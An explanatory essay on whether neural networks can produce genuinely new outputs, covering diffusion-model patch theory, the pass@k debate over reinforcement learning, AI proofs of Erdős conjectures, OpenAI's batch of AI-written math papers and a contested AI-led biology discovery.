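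A drawback of the correction is that it requires choosing among several proposed definitions of shared information. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of the approach, notes that the uncorrected measure avoids this choice. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) compares the formal properties of the competing definitions but leaves tests on real data to future work. The estimates in Rajpal and Goodman's networks also assume normally distributed variables, so they capture only linear relationships. If a unit predicted the representation in a purely nonlinear way, the sum would miss its contribution and Ψ would be too high.

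Results from other kinds of network are mixed. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in agents trained by reinforcement learning, causal emergence correlates with the reward and predicts its final level. Causal emergence was largely unrelated to standard measures of representation. For any given measure and task, at most 6% of runs showed a significant correlation, about as many as would be expected by chance. Causal emergence therefore seems to reflect something that the standard measures don't.

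*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) found the opposite trend in agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to reduce its expected surprise. A related overall score fell after training, mostly because the component measuring how much information the whole carries about individual parts dropped from 3.41 to 1.22. The component measuring how much information the whole carries about its own collective future rose from about −0.52 to 0.12, and was positive in 22 of 30 training runs. Someone who looked only at the overall score would conclude that training made these agents less emergent.

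## Can a network produce anything that its training data did not contain?

A circuit or coarse-graining that forms during training is new inside the network, but people who doubt that machines can create anything new are usually thinking of outputs, such as pictures, proofs and discoveries. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform.

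In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to Lovelace's objection that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. He also asked how people could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they had been taught. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what went on inside it. This is true of neural networks, where nobody specifies what each hidden unit should do. The modern version of Lovelace's objection is therefore that a network can only return what its training examples contained.

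### New compared with what?

An output can be new compared with the training data, with what the system could do before, or with what people know. The modular-addition network was trained on 30% of the possible sums. Its correct answers to the other 70% were absent from its data, and it could not give them before it grokked, but they added nothing to human knowledge. A model can also add to human knowledge by pointing out a pattern in its training data that nobody had noticed.

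The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. She also described three ways of arriving at new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within accepted rules, as when a composer writes a new melody in an established style. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden also required a creative idea to have value, which rules out random noise even though it is nearly always new.

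### A mosaic of training patches

The images that small generators produce can be compared unusually directly with the training data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives a formula that predicts the individual images such a generator will produce.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. During training, the designers add noise to real images, and the network learns in which direction to change the pixels to make a noisy image more probable. For a finite training set, the best possible answer is

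direction = Σ W(T | x) · (√ᾱ T − x) / (1 − ᾱ)

where x is the noisy image and the sum runs over all training images T. The number ᾱ falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise, and W(T | x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of T. Each training image pulls x towards a slightly faded copy of itself, in proportion to this probability. As x gets closer to one of them, that image's probability rises and its pull grows stronger, until x becomes an exact copy.

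A network that fully achieved its training objective could therefore produce only copies of its training data. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality must come from failing to achieve it, and they attribute this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation symmetry. Locality means that the change to each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. Translation symmetry means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli work out the best possible answer under each constraint.

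| Constraint | Resulting images |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training images |
| Translation symmetry | Training images shifted to new positions |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position in any training image |

Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. If black is −1 and white is +1, the formula gives the probability of white as

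1 / (1 + e^(−2√ᾱ S / (1 − ᾱ)))

where S is the sum of the pixel values that the network can use. At ᾱ = 0.5, a rise in S from 0.5 to 2 raises the probability of white from 80% to 99.7%, so a slight majority soon becomes overwhelming. Without the locality constraint, S covers the whole image and every pixel moves towards the same colour. If the network can use only the 3×3 patch around each pixel, distant parts of the image can move towards different colours. In the finished image, every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

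Many images meet this condition. For example, vertical stripes meet it if each stripe is at least two pixels wide. On a grid 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap round, stripes alone give about 4.9 million different images from a training set of two images.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two types of convolutional network on small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They gave the same starting noise to each network and to the formula. The median r² between the two resulting images was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset (1 would be perfect agreement). The only information the formula needed from the trained networks was the patch size, which starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels towards the end of image generation.

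A well-known fault of image generators is that they sometimes draw trousers with three legs. This happens because the late steps add detail to each small patch of the picture without using information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

The formula has no hidden units and works directly with patches from the training images, yet it produces nearly the same new images as the trained networks. An output far from anything in the training data is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has developed new internal features.

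### Where the patch theory fails

Many image generators also contain attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with one such network on 100 images and found a median r² of 0.77. A formula that only copies training images scored 0.48, so local patches still explain part of the result. But where the formula predicted a mosaic, the network often produced a recognisable object with a smooth background. In some cases, the two images looked little alike even though their pixels correlated fairly well.

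The assumption of translation symmetry can also fail. One of the convolutional networks produced well-structured faces, and the version of the theory without this symmetry predicted them better. In that dataset, eyes and mouths appear in about the same place in every picture, so position is useful information.

Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. In 2025, Artem Lukoianov and colleagues argued that it comes mainly from the images, in which nearby pixels are strongly correlated, rather than from the network's architecture. Their evidence was that a simple linear method without a convolutional design develops similar locality. This would help explain why one of Kamb and Ganguli's networks used small patches although its architecture gave it access to the whole image. Even if Lukoianov and colleagues are right about the source of locality, the mosaics still come from it.

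### Does recombination count as novelty?

A mosaic is a clear case of Boden's combinational creativity, because it differs from every training image but is made entirely of patches from them. It is new in the same way that a sentence made of old words can be new. In the random hierarchy model, too, a network that has learned which strings are synonyms can classify inputs it has never seen.

It seems more useful to ask what a combination achieves that its parts do not guarantee. Matching patches guarantees that neighbouring parts of an image fit together, but not that trousers in the image have two legs. Mathematics is a stricter test, because a formal proof consists entirely of permitted steps, most of them already used in other proofs, and can still establish something nobody knew. Recombination is therefore compatible with every non-transformational kind of novelty described here, and perhaps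 with transformational novelty too, since new rules often combine parts of old ones.

### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it did not have before. In the usual method for mathematics and programming, a language model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The model before this stage is called the base model.

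The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 30% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. The average scores are then:

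| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more problems if someone checks a hundred of its answers to each.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the score for a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256,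 the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

With many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working. They checked six of the hardest competition problems that the base model had solved, and for five of them they found at least one correct line of reasoning. In a test on only two problems, the base model also assigned the trained model's answers as high a probability as the answers it tended to give itself. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more reliable without adding new reasoning. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on worked solutions from a stronger one raised its score at every k. This gives the model an ability it lacked before, but the ability comes from its training data.

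The limit exists partly because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.1% and the model makes eight attempts at each problem, it has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can commit the model to a wrong approach before a rare correct one turns up, which would explain why the trained model can no longer solve some problems that the base model could.

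### Newly composed skills

In a more controlled experiment, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) taught a language model a set of functions that alter strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems where it had to apply one function to the result of another. The model became able to solve combinations that had not occurred in training, including chains of more than two functions. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect.

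*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on long chains if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it did not help, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Different starting models may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues' model had already learned from ordinary text and code, where one operation often applies to the result of another, so it may have had some ability to compose functions before reinforcement learning began.

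Tests on harder mathematics also give mixed results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving other problems that it had solved before. Part of the gain could be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But when training used only problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, which is harder to explain by chance.

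*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), an October preprint by an independent researcher, has the broadest comparison, covering 20 publicly released models. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer before reaching the length limit, giving correct answers more often, and solving problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Under tight length limits, finishing earlier accounted for 82% of the change. When the models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from giving correct answers more often.

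After subtracting problems that only the base model solved, to correct for chance, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these apparent gains held up under repeated testing or a reading of the answers. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable, which makes the small gains more striking. But all the base models already produced long chains of reasoning, and most had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

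*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the distribution of models' outputs but not their internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. This supports Yue and colleagues' account, though the finding covers only one kind of representation.

Reliability and new ability are harder to separate than the dispute suggests, because whether an ability is new compared with the earlier model depends partly on how many attempts we allow. In the earlier example of a ten-token answer, raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 95% raised the share of fully correct answers from 0.1% to 60%. If reinforcement learning did the same for a solution with ten steps, no step would be new, but the ability would almost certainly appear new in a test with eight attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model would probably solve the problem too.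 With enough attempts, even random typing would produce any proof.

### Open problems in mathematics

Asking a network to solve an open problem tests whether it can produce something new to human knowledge, provided the problem really is open. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, did not know about.

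*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a more careful test, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he judged especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none.

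GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs and proved one about the prime factors of sums. It also disproved a third, but this did not count because it cost $405. The third conjecture concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} form such a set, as do {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model's counterexample shows that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

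In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five, at a combined cost of more than $220,000. The model disproved the colouring conjecture in all six of its attempts at it, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that it had used three different arguments. Such variety would be hard to explain if the model were repeating one lucky guess.

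No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known when the test began, so the model could not have memorised one. It may still have combined known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that many solutions to open problems do this, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing technique. Experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains an important new idea. Quanta Magazine described one earlier AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, which is better evidence that the idea was fruitful than the proof's correctness alone.

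### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

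Checking has confirmed some results and overturned others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Mint credits OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

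A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI results. Epoch AI's list of conjectures is a useful cross-check because Bloom chose the problems, and Epoch fixed their formal statements, before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the test, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. The page counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so 17 is not the model's score.

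These results make it very hard to maintain that a network can only repeat what people already know. It is less certain how much the manuscripts add to human understanding. Infobae reports that the quality of the writing varies widely and that one mathematician could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. It is also unclear how much people contributed to the results, because OpenAI has not published the prompts. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself as well as answering them, since the questions seemed too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

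### A contested discovery in biology

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new enzymes of this kind. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 candidates and selected the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of these enzymes.

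The enzyme was already known, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out, so Anthropic's claim is about the pattern and its connection with the enzyme. The pattern resembles one found in CRISPR, the bacterial system that a widely used gene-editing method is based on. Nobody has yet shown what the new system does or that it can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

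Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it for code and drafts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot access them. No public evidence shows that the group's findings reached the model.

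If Mestre's account is correct, his group of specialists had already made the discovery, though it was absent from the published literature. It may also have been absent from Claude's training data, in which case Claude found it independently. If the group's findings did enter the training data, the agents may only have recognised something the model had already learned. Dated records from Copenhagen could show who found the system first, but showing whether Claude found it independently would require an outside examination of Anthropic's training data.
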